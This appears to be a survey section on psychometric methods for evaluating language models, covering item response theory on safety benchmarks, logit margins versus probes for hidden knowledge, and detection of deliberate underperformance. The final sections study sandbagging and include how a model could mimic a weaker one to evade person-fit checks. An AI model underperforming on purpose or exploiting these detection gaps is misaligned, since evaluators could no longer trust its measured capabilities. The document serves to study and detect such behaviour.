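### Guessing and slips in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether guessing and slip parameters improve IRT's description of about 170 language models. They fitted the one-, two-, three- and four-parameter models to each benchmark and compared them with two standard measures:

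AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of language models, and L is the probability that the fitted version assigns to the observed answers. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. Extra parameters can always improve L, so AIC adds a penalty of 2 points per parameter, and BIC adds about 5.1 with about 170 language models.

Adding a guessing floor improved AIC on only one benchmark, HarmBench, which tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. The 296 extra parameters added a penalty of 592 points, but the better fit lowered AIC by 652, for a net improvement of 60. Under BIC the penalty was about 1,515 points, so the score worsened by 863. The researchers suggest that the floor may reflect a lenient judge that sometimes marked unsafe responses as safe, so the improvement in AIC may have nothing to do with guessing.

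Adding a slip ceiling did not produce the best AIC on any benchmark, and BIC never preferred the three- or four-parameter model. But a computing failure partly explains the four-parameter results. A useless parameter should raise AIC by at most 2 points, because the program can set the floor to 0 or the ceiling to 1. On AdvBench, another test of refusals, adding 520 floors and 520 ceilings should have raised AIC by at most 2,080 points, but it rose by 2,834. The researchers attribute this to fitting up to about 5,000 parameters to some 170 rows of answers. The program's default priors for floors and ceilings also make these comparisons approximate.

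The results do not rule out slips or guesses by language models. Suppose the two-parameter model predicts that 50 strong language models will get an item right 99% of the time, but slips reduce their true success rate to 95%. Allowing for slips would improve the fit by about 4.1 points on average, enough to improve AIC but not BIC. The real gain would be smaller because the two-parameter curve can flatten to fit some of the misses. With only 20 strong language models, the gain would be about 1.7 points, too little to improve either measure.

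The Rasch model also had a better BIC than the two-parameter model on seven of the eight benchmarks, although discriminations varied roughly tenfold and another statistical test strongly rejected equal discriminations on all eight. If selecting models by BIC can miss such large differences, it could easily miss real slips too. The researchers had also collected one response per item at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a language model's output, so random slips would be rare in these data even if they were common in ordinary use. Data from more language models would help, except in the case that Maris and Bechger describe, where equal discriminations make the guessing rate impossible to determine.

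Even the two-parameter model could not be fitted reliably on its own at this sample size. The researchers randomly split the language models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They chose the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. The table below shows averages over ten splits.

| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Discrimination retained with priors |
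|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, the items that looked best had mostly benefited from luck. Regularising the estimates with priors on discrimination and difficulty pulled extreme values towards typical ones and made item selection more reliable. However, both random halves of the models contain members of the large families, so the estimates could be less stable for a new family.

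### Whether the estimates measure the intended ability

A precise estimate can still measure the wrong thing. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, call a test valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab stresses that statistics alone cannot establish validity, because doing so also requires theory and knowledge of the subject.

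Language models with high abilities on HarmBench tended to have low abilities on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that merely look harmful. HarmBench ability therefore partly reflects a general readiness to refuse. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities across the eight safety benchmarks, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but caution that these names summarise statistical patterns and that nobody has yet validated them.

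Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. This factor correlated with the number of parameters in each language model, and Kearns concluded that it was a proxy for size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, assumes that size influences several capabilities, which then influence scores, and it allows for measurement error. Under this model, the largest factor accounted for only 41%.

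The size term probably did not remove the dominant factor. Kearns had also replaced the straight-line relationship between capabilities and scores with an S-shaped one. When he made that change without including size, the largest factor again accounted for 41%.

Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to learn how it depended on those capabilities, then predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model and 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components, which ignores measurement error. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The structured capabilities model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but it would do at least that well about 18% of the time if each method were equally likely to do better on each subtask.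 One subtask, about sequences of events, accounted for about 70% of the average advantage.

Predictions from size alone had a much larger error of 3.56, so both sets of estimated capabilities contain useful information beyond size. Capability estimates can correlate with size without being flawed, just as children's reading ability rises with age without being merely a measure of age. Stanford AIMS Lab treats a similar result, that IRT ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as a connection between measurement theory and research on how language models improve with scale. Neither correlation shows that ability causes the answers. Kearns makes no causal claim and suggests that researchers could test for causes by altering the parts of a network linked to a capability.

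It is also unclear whether tests designed for people are valid for language models. Säuberli and colleagues compared language models' answers with human data from educational tests and concluded that training the models to follow instructions had not made them respond like people. They had data on relatively few items, and some required pictures that text-only models could not see. A model might have the tested ability but use it differently from a pupil, so an unusual pattern of answers does not prove that the test is invalid.

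Human results are a poor guide to what language models' scores mean. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that tests correlate when their items vary enough in difficulty to separate the members of a population. Two tests that correlate strongly among pupils may therefore barely correlate among language models that answer nearly every item correctly. Item difficulties may also differ between people and language models, as the models' trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" suggests. Evaluators who use a human test therefore have to re-estimate its item parameters from language models' answers, and there are far fewer language models than pupils.

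## Whether missing knowledge is hidden inside or visible in output probabilities

With item response theory, an evaluator assesses one language model by comparing it with many others, but there are often too few others for a precise estimate. The evaluator can instead gather more information about that model, either from its activations or from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Probabilities are easier to get because some developers report them for models whose activations are private. If the probabilities contain most of what a probe can find in the activations, evaluators will rarely need internal access.

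### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separately measures how well someone can tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains this with a memory test. A person studies 25 faces, then sees the same faces again and says whether each one is familiar. Someone who says yes to all 25 may have an excellent memory or none at all, so the test must also include new faces.

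In this theory, every face produces a feeling of familiarity, which is stronger on average for old faces than for new ones. The person says yes when the feeling exceeds a threshold, or criterion. Let H be the share of old faces that get a yes, and F the share of new faces that do. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average old face and the average new one. The bias, c, measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between them, and a negative value means a tendency to say yes. Wixted compares a person with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 with another who has H = 0.98 and F = 0.50. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second person's accuracy is 74% rather than 84% because they say yes more readily.

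*Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* explains that d′ can represent how much people know when they judge whether statements are true. On Jiang and Zhai's ordering puzzles, GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to about 99% of the questions where "yes" was correct and 57% of those where it was not, which gives a d′ of 2.1 and a c of −1.2. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, its accuracy would be about 85% instead of 71%.

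These formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all of them. The AUC depends only on ranking, so it avoids this assumption and is usually the safer measure of sensitivity.

Researchers who use probes can also forget to include incorrect answers. Ye and colleagues measured a model's knowledge by averaging the probe's scores over correct answers only. A probe that gave every answer a high score, whether correct or incorrect, would do well on this measure.

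### A model that said yes 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for hidden knowledge in a task with only two possible answers. They used 600 short arguments, with each of 30 logical structures written on 20 topics. The model read the premises and a candidate conclusion, then answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 trials used the valid conclusion, and the rest used a version made invalid by one edit, such as adding a "not" or swapping two names.

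Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But its logit margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. The margin distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. The model never answered NO because even its lowest margin was above zero, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

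The researchers therefore raised the threshold. They chose the best threshold on 29 of the logical structures, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. A threshold at the median margin did equally well without any labelled examples, although setting it required knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

A linear probe, also tested on structures left out of its training, had an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%, so one number recovered 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe's. These results almost exactly match signal detection theory, which predicts that, with bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy is 80% for an AUC of 0.887 and 90% for an AUC of 0.964.

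The probe had less to add in larger models from the same family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage in AUC fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest, where it was barely distinguishable from zero. The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO, a failure unrelated to logic. At 4B, the probe was right on 63% of the 82 trials that the model got wrong. But it was wrong on about 30 that the model got right, so its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%.

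These results also help explain why some prompts work. When Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples before the question, the smallest model's accuracy rose to 81.4%, about the same as with the fitted threshold. The average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, while the AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). The examples mostly moved the threshold rather than teaching the model logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold could achieve, so the reasoning probably did more than move the threshold.

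The threshold also depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers tested 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, using five models from three families. Accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the AUC varied much less. A threshold chosen for one phrasing worked only partly for another, with accuracies between 63% and 83%. The 0.6B model already answered YES almost every time before it was trained on human preferences, so that training did not cause the problem.

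Logical reasoning explains only part of the probe's success. When the researchers removed the premises and showed the model only the conclusion, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, so some invalid conclusions must have sounded implausible on their own. For conclusions in which two things had swapped roles, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe did depend on the argument in those cases.

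### Miscalibrated, concealed or undetected

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and a probe to distinguish three explanations. If the margin ranks right answers above wrong ones, the model is miscalibrated, and a new threshold will fix it. If only the probe does, the knowledge is concealed, and an evaluator needs internal access to find it. If neither does, the knowledge is undetected. It may be absent, or present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

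The researchers built a maze task to check that their method doesn't find knowledge where there is none. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true end of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A probe that saw only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, Qwen3-0.6B again said YES every time, but the margin's AUC was only 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost no knowledge to recover.

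On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This difference of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, although the paper emphasises how little the probe adds. Assuming bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would classify about 56% of cases correctly using the margin and 65% using the probe. Output probabilities may therefore miss more of what a model knows when it can only partly do a task.

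A new threshold also doesn't help when the ranking is backwards. The researchers asked some models to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every valid conclusion below the invalid ones. Accuracy stayed near 50% whatever the threshold. Reversing the margin would give an AUC of 0.97, so the information was still in the output, but an evaluator would need some labelled examples to know to reverse it.

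Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and found that the margin can rank false statements above true ones even with ordinary answer words. For the base version of Apertus, an open 8B model, the margin had a d′ of −0.88, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.27. Reversing the margin would raise the AUC to only 0.73, while a probe classified every statement correctly, so the model looks like it has a large amount of concealed knowledge.

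But every statement in that set contained "not", so the probe could succeed by learning that a mismatched city and country meant "true". Its perfect score shows that the model's activations contained the geography, but not that the model had applied the negation. Laubrock supports this reading with another result: a probe trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated ones backwards, as if the word weren't there. After the model was fine-tuned on example conversations, the same probe ranked them mostly correctly, and the model's answers separated true from false perfectly. Fine-tuning may have taught Apertus to apply the negation, instead of revealing a conclusion it had already reached.

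Laubrock also asked models whether people or AI systems had written a set of German texts. Probes did much better than the models' answers, which often ranked the texts backwards. But a classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so sorting the texts didn't require access to the language model.

It is unclear how far the results of Villuri and colleagues apply beyond artificial English tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their tasks also supplied all the information needed, so the models didn't have to recall facts. Gekhman and colleagues found a 40% gap for factual questions. A badly placed threshold cannot explain this gap, because their measure, K, depends only on how answers are ranked. Their external scores even included the probability that the model would call an answer correct, which is similar to a margin.

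Villuri and colleagues give a reason to check such results for simpler explanations. When they asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness as well as or better than a probe. Their models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The short names in Gekhman and colleagues' questions contain fewer such clues, so hidden knowledge is still a plausible explanation for some of that gap.

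### A bias term for each model

A tendency to answer "yes" differs from random slips, which affect "yes" and "no" items alike and often disappear when the evaluator runs the item again. Qwen3-0.6B missed only the invalid conclusions, and it would miss the same 600 again if it always gave its most probable answer. Lucky guesses don't explain its right answers either, since random guessing would get about half of each kind right. The model got every valid conclusion right and had a good deal of information about which ones were valid.

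The usual item response formulas have nowhere to put such a tendency. If many models share it, "no" items will seem harder than they are, and "yes" items may appear to have a high guessing rate. A statistician could add a bias, β, for each model:

logit P = a(θ − b) + uβ

P is the chance of a right answer, and u is 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". If a(θ − b) = 1 and β = 2, the model will get 95% of "yes" items right but only 27% of "no" items. Without the bias, it would get 73% of both. Psychologists already combine item response theory with signal detection theory in a similar way to score human memory tests.

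Estimating β requires a benchmark with both "yes" and "no" items. Even then, the response matrix shows only whether one model leans towards "yes" more than another, because the predictions stay the same if every β rises by the same amount while "yes" items become harder and "no" items easier to match. To set the absolute level of β, the statistician could assume that the two kinds of item are equally difficult on average, or fix the difference in some other way.

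Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, solve this problem with questions whose answers follow from a rule. One question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is wise. The rule calculates how much closer the tool would bring the room to its normal state, and the correct answer is "yes" if the result is above zero. The researchers plot how often a model answers "yes" against this result and fit a logistic curve. Its slope measures sensitivity, and the point where it crosses 50% measures the threshold.

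The researchers tested 44 open models. Of the 21 whose thresholds they could estimate well with reasoning turned off, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted, so language models don't always lean towards "yes". Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10, despite being the same size. The researchers then reversed the question for 16 models, asking, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four models, the low rate of "yes" answers was mostly due to a preference for the word "No". The other twelve still recommended the tool less often than the rule warranted after the researchers corrected for this preference.

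These thresholds are approximate. In nine of the 21 models, the share of yes answers never reached 50%, so the crossing point comes from extending the curve beyond the data. The thresholds also didn't consistently predict a model's bias on other benchmarks. Villuri and colleagues found that changing the wording could switch a model from always saying YES to always saying NO. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting questions into yes/no form significantly changed the answers of five models, across nine tasks and three languages. Evaluators should therefore estimate β separately for each model and prompt format.

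If a model always says "yes", this formula can fit its right-or-wrong scores with almost any ability, as long as β is large enough. Using probabilities avoids this problem. Suppose a model's average margin in favor of "yes" is 4 on "yes" items and 2 on "no" items of the same difficulty. It will answer "yes" to nearly everything, but we can still calculate that β is (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and a(θ − b) is (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

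### Probabilities in item response theory

Takayama and Shimizu call their method fractional-response IRT. It uses such probabilities in the two-parameter model, although without a bias term. The expected score on an item is

μ = σ(1.702a(θ − b))

The constant 1.702 only changes the unit of a. The observed score, q, is 1 or 0 if the data contain only right and wrong answers. If probabilities are available, q is the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. The program looks for abilities and item parameters that maximise the sum, over all answers, of

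q ln μ + (1 − q) ln(1 − μ)

For scores of 1 and 0, this expression is the usual log-probability of the answers. For a probability of 0.7, it is largest when μ is also 0.7, so the same formula works for both kinds of data. Using it for both assumes that they would have the same average for a given model and item.

If that assumption holds, probabilities are less noisy than right-or-wrong scores. A model with a 70% chance of success scores either 1 or 0 on each attempt, with a standard deviation of 0.46. In their simulations, Takayama and Shimizu assumed that a reported probability of about 0.7 would have a standard deviation of only 0.10. They started with right-or-wrong scores from 100 simulated models. Adding probabilities from 50 more models made the item parameter estimates slightly more precise than adding right-or-wrong scores from another 100. But adding right-or-wrong scores from a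 few models to probabilities from 100 models made the estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise scores equal weight.

The researchers then applied their method to 6,544 entries from two public evaluation projects that used MMLU's 14,042 questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied probabilities for 6,465 of them, HELM supplied right-or-wrong scores for 57, and both projects had tested the other 22. Combining the data put models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, which had only right-or-wrong scores, on the same scale as the rest.

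For the 22 models with both kinds of data, the typical standard error of an ability estimate was 0.126 with probabilities, 0.502 with right-or-wrong scores and 0.175 with both. Probabilities alone were about four times as precise as right-or-wrong scores, which would need about 16 times as many questions to match them. A few subjects with very large errors inflate these figures. In a typical subject, probabilities were about three times as precise, equivalent to having nine times as many questions.

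A smaller standard error doesn't make an estimate correct. HELM's scores tended to produce higher ability estimates than the leaderboard's probabilities did for the same models. One reason is how answers are scored. A model that assigns 0.6 to the right option on every question has an average probability of 0.6, but it gets every question right if it always picks the most probable option. Converting the leaderboard's probabilities into right and wrong answers this way brought the results much closer to HELM's.

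Probabilities also reveal little about abilities that require reasoning. The program gave a discrimination of zero to 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions, compared with 5 of the 193 on government and politics. Models had to choose an option immediately, and probably few could solve a mathematics problem that way. The extended reasoning that helped Qwen3-0.6B with logic would not appear in such data.

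Using probabilities does not remove bias by itself either. Qwen3-0.6B gave NO a lower probability than YES for every invalid conclusion, so its score on each of these items would still be below 0.5. In multiple-choice tests, a preference for option A causes the same problem. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address it by modelling the probabilities of all the options instead of only the correct one. They estimate each model's preference for certain positions separately from its ability, along with how sharply it favours its top choice and what it falls back on when an item is too hard.

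### Choosing between the methods

No published study appears to apply both latent-trait models and probes to the same language models and items. Such a study could test whether a language model has the relevant knowledge when it fails items that IRT predicted it would probably get right. Researchers would take the items the model got wrong and group them by their predicted chance of success. If the predictions identify hidden knowledge, the margin and the probe should favour the right answer more often when the predicted chance was high. The probe would also need the usual controls for wording.

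For now, the choice depends mainly on what access an evaluator has and which errors would do the most harm.

| Method | Access needed | What it counts as knowledge | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | Scores from many language models | A position on an ability scale | One or a few abilities explain the scores | Shared biases distort abilities and difficulties |
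| Cognitive diagnosis models | Scores from many language models and a Q-matrix | Mastery of listed skills | The Q-matrix lists the right skills | Unlisted skills and hard items look like slips |
| Output probabilities | Probabilities of the possible answers | Ranking right answers above wrong ones | The model can reach the answer without writing out its reasoning | Reversed rankings and knowledge that doesn't reach the output |
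| Probes | Activations and, usually, labelled examples | Information that a simple classifier can read | The model uses the same information | The probe relies on wording or other surface clues |

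## Detecting deliberate underperformance from patterns of answers

Latent-trait models attribute a wrong answer to low ability or chance, so they don't account for sandbagging, in which a language model answers wrongly on purpose. Adding items reduces the effect of random errors, but a language model that sandbags consistently still looks less able than it is, and a longer test only makes that underestimate more precise. Evaluators therefore look for other signs in the answers, such as failures on items that should have been easy, scores below chance, or a sudden preference for one answer letter.

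### Failing like a weaker model

Suppose the Rasch model holds and a language model with an ability of 2 tries to appear to have an ability of 0. To imitate that ability exactly, it must deliberately miss 10% of the easy items it could have answered correctly, 43% of the medium ones and 76% of the hard ones. A cruder method is to miss 37% of all the items it could have answered correctly, regardless of difficulty. Both methods give an average score of 50% on the items below.

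| Item difficulty | Honest, ability 2 | Imitating ability 0 | Failing regardless of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 88% | 62% |
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 32% |

The success rates in the third column are exactly those of an honest model with an ability of 0. If the answers are also independent, no statistic calculated from right-or-wrong scores can distinguish the two. The cruder method is easier to detect because its success rate falls too slowly as the items get harder.

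To imitate a weaker model perfectly, a sandbagging model needs a good estimate of how difficult each item is for weaker models. It may not have one, but evaluators can't count on that. Taylor and colleagues found that models trained to underperform could do so without leaving signs in their outputs or written reasoning.

### The person-fit statistic l_z

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a test-taker's response pattern is at its estimated ability. Testing organisations use these statistics to look for cheating and careless answers. One of the most popular is l_z, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes in a form equivalent to

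l_z = (l − E) / SD

Here l is the log-likelihood of the responses, the sum of ln P for every right answer and ln(1 − P) for every wrong one, where P is the predicted chance of success. E and SD are the mean and standard deviation l would have if the IRT model were correct. A large negative value of the statistic means that the answers are much less probable than usual for a test-taker of that ability.

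Suppose a language model's estimated ability implies the following chances of success on five items. The table shows two ways of getting three of them right.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | l | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | | |
| Three easiest right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | 0.91 |
| Three hardest right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −8.18 | −5.07 |

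The expected log-likelihood is −2.31 and its standard deviation is 1.16, so the first pattern gives (−1.25 + 2.31) / 1.16 = 0.91 and the second gives (−8.18 + 2.31) / 1.16, or about −5.07. Both patterns have the same score, so the Rasch model would give them the same ability.

If l_z followed a normal distribution, a value of −5.07 or lower would occur about once in five million tests. With only five items, it actually occurs about once in 1,700, so evaluators need longer tests before they can use the normal distribution to interpret l_z. They also need items of varied difficulty, because if all the items are equally difficult and equally discriminating, the log-likelihood depends only on the number of right answers, and the pattern of answers adds no information.

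Another complication is that the evaluator estimates the ability from the same answers. The estimate moves to fit those answers, which makes them look more normal than they are. Sinharay explains that the variance of l_z is then below 1 even on long tests, so cut-offs taken from a standard bell curve miss some unusual patterns. In 2001 Snijders derived a correction, which Sinharay's paper reaches by a simpler route. When the ability is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance of l becomes approximately

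Var(l) − (Σ P′w)² / I

In this formula, w is ln(P/(1 − P)), P′ is the slope of an item's success curve at the estimated ability, and I is the total Fisher information. For the five items above, under the Rasch model, the correction reduces the variance only from 1.34 to 1.29. The effect is larger when most items are easy, or most are hard, for the test-taker.

With enough items, person-fit should easily detect the cruder kind of sandbagging in the first table. On 60 items, 20 at each difficulty, the model that fails regardless of difficulty would average an l_z of about −4.4. The perfect imitator would average about 0, as an honest model would.

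### An experiment with over-cautious models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, scoring each refusal as a correct answer. Their system prompts told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In "uniform" runs, this instruction applied to every request. In "targeted" runs, it applied only to the category of harm in which the model was weakest, and in "triggered" runs, only to requests containing a certain phrase. The researchers presented the instruction plainly, through a persona or with an incentive.

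The cut-off comes from 171 language models run without these prompts. Of these, 10% scored −0.87 or lower, so a cut-off of −0.87 gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same rate would require a cut-off of −1.28. The table shows how many runs the test flagged.

| Instruction | Targeted | Triggered | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
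| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Total | 28 of 31 (90%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The results fit the theory. A model that becomes cautious about only some requests refuses ones it would normally answer while still answering others that most models refuse, whereas a model that becomes more cautious about everything looks like an honest model that refuses more often. With the plain instruction, reducing the test to 100 items hardly changed the results. Person-fit flagged all 11 targeted runs and one of the 11 uniform runs.

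To detect uniform changes, the researchers gave the models a 40-item test and compared the estimated ability with an earlier estimate. Uniform instructions raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units and at most 3.94, while selective instructions raised it by 0.24 to 0.35. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Combining it with person-fit detected 94% to 97% of runs in all three groups.

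Most alarms could be false even at these detection rates. Suppose 1% of models sandbag, and person-fit catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 10%. More than nine in ten flagged models would then be honest. Flagging a model when either test raises an alarm can't lower the false-alarm rate and may raise it.

The models in the experiment became more cautious, which is different from hiding knowledge. Their estimated "ability", which here means a tendency to refuse, went up. A model can refuse a request without knowing the correct answer or deciding which questions a weaker model would miss. The formula for l_z treats unexpected successes and failures alike, so it could in principle detect hidden knowledge too, but these results don't show whether a model concealing its knowledge of chemistry would produce an equally improbable pattern of answers.

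The individual rates are also imprecise because each cell has only about ten runs. If runs are independent, 8 detections out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that prompted models may be easier to catch than models that vary their answers more cleverly. They also note that they did not test models trained to evade detection.

Comparing a model's estimated ability with a past estimate works only if the model was not deliberately underperforming at the time. A model that has done so since its first evaluation has a low baseline and won't show a shift. Estimates can also shift for innocent reasons. In one study, a commercial service's scored results changed within two months on 33.6% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. The provider may have updated or replaced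 the model.

Honest models can also have unusual response patterns. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies a person-fit statistic to results on medical benchmarks. Models with high ability on a topic mostly had normal values, but those with abilities below −1 had a much wider range, with more large negative values. A single cut-off would therefore flag honest weak models more often than honest strong ones. This makes sandbagging harder to detect, because a strong model that sandbags successfully gets a low ability estimate and has to be compared with these weak models. Evaluators could reduce the problem by setting a separate cut-off for each ability level, if they had enough honest models at each level.

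### Scores below chance

Clinicians face a similar problem when a patient may be faking memory loss. They can ask multiple-choice questions and compare the patient's score with the score expected from guessing. Someone who remembers nothing should score at about chance, while someone who knows the answers and avoids them may score lower. The clinical review *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* treats scores significantly below chance as the essential indicator of malingering, or faking an impairment.

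On 100 items with four options each, guessing gives an average of 25 right answers, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.33. A score of 12 is three standard deviations below chance. The binomial probability of scoring 12 or lower by guessing is about one in a thousand.

The test needs enough items for a score to be significantly below chance. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* recommends choosing the number of trials and options so that guessing has both an upper and a lower limit. With ten options, for example, a test needs at least 29 items for a score of zero to be significant at the 5% level. With four options, 11 items are enough. The paper also notes that a score below the lower limit can come from a technical or procedural error, which for a language model could be a set of wrong answer keys. Questions designed around common misconceptions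 could also push an honest model below chance.

The larger problem is that sandbagging rarely has to go so far. Suppose a model knows the answers to some items, guesses on the rest, and deliberately misses a fraction f of the ones it knows. With M options, its expected score falls below chance only if

f > 1 − 1/M

To score below chance on a four-option test, a model must deliberately miss more than three quarters of the items it could answer, and on a ten-option test more than 90%. These thresholds are the same however much the model knows. A model that deliberately misses half the items it could answer will not be caught by checking for below-chance scores on these tests, however long they are.

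People who fake an impairment often avoid scoring below chance. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that below-chance tests catch 40% to 60% of malingerers in laboratory studies and clear about 95% of honest test-takers. About 40% of malingerers say they chose wrong answers, but 45% to 50% say they mixed right and wrong answers to stay near chance.

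Changes in accuracy with item difficulty can reveal some of these people. Orthey and colleagues describe a study by Frederick and Foster in which malingerers scored below chance on easy items but approached chance on hard ones. Honest test-takers normally start above chance and fall towards it as the items get harder. The l_z statistic detects patterns like the malingerers'.

Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red-green colour blindness over 100 trials, then analysed the 73 who said they had mixed right and wrong answers. Each trial showed a red and a green shape and asked for the green one. In the standard version, the total score detected these students barely better than chance (AUC 0.53), but the number of switches between right and wrong answers did better (AUC 0.69). People who try to look random switch about 60% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from random answers.

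For half the students, the researchers made the colours fainter on some trials. This should make no difference to a colour-blind person, but errors were significantly related to faintness for 28% of these students, compared with 5% of simulated colour-blind people.

Counting switches probably won't work for language models that answer each item in a separate conversation, because a model can't balance its answers against earlier ones it never sees. Changing how difficult an item looks is more promising. For example, an evaluator could put easy questions in technical language and check whether the model fails them more often than honest models do. The evaluator would have to show that the technical wording didn't make the questions harder for honest models.

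### Favouring a letter instead of avoiding the answer

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small language models score below chance when instructed to "deliberately underperform". Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered 2,000 physics, law, psychology and economics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing.

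Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly gave the same answers as before. The instruction had a large effect only on Llama-3-8B. Depending on the subject, Llama missed 35% to 70% of the items it had previously answered correctly, less than the 90% needed to score below chance.

When told to underperform, Llama also favored certain letters, choosing E 32% of the time and F 26% of the time. Its honest answers were spread almost evenly across the ten letters. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction to underperform raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points. A model that was identifying the right answers and avoiding them would not improve on these questions.

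A more specific instruction, to choose the answer least likely to be correct, reduced Qwen's accuracy to 2.4% in economics and 3% in physics, and Phi's to 3% in psychology and economics. These models could therefore avoid correct answers, but the general instruction to underperform did not make them do so. Llama's accuracy stayed above 10% even with the specific instruction.

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options of every question to test whether Llama's preference for E and F came from the content of the options in those positions. When Llama was sandbagging, it chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% afterwards, so the preference was mostly for the position or letter. After the rotation, it got 72% of items right when E was correct and only 4% when A was correct.

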